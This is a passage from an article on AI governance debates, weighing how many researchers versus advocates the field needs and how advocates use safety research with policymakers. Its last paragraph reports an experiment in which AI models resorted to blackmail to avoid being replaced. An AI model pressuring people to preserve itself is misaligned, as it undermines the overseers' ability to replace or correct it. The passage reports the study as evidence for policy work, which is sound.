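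The dispute over messages is also about how the field should divide its money and people. The Washington lobbyist who criticised disguised think tanks estimated in spring 2025 that the United States had about 203 full-time researchers on AI governance and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He excluded government employees and technical safety scientists. He compared researchers to surveyors, arguing that one surveyor is very useful to 1,000 builders, but that two people building houses should not have one of them surveying full time.

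His experience in Congress supports his view. In one month he met at least five offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, and one official later needed help explaining what a data centre was. Advocates can fill these gaps in knowledge without new research. The head of the French think tank would like at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. Both men ran advocacy groups that needed donations, so they stood to benefit if donors agreed with them.

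Alfour goes further and counts much technical safety work among the Spectre's distractions. Several of his readers objected. One thought that good physicists should probably study how AI models work inside, good economists should study AI's effects on the economy, and good speakers should talk to politicians. This reader argued that without the research, companies could tell legislators that nobody knew whether their systems were dangerous. Ben Lake's speech on superintelligence relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, and García Martínez also uses Apollo's work in her briefings.

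Research also differs from the surveyor's work in the building-site comparison, because every campaigner can use the same experiment, while a survey helps only one site. The head of the French think tank used to believe that advocates already had enough demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour. Then researchers published an experiment in which AI models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. He now uses it in all his presentations to policymakers and considers it his best evidence.
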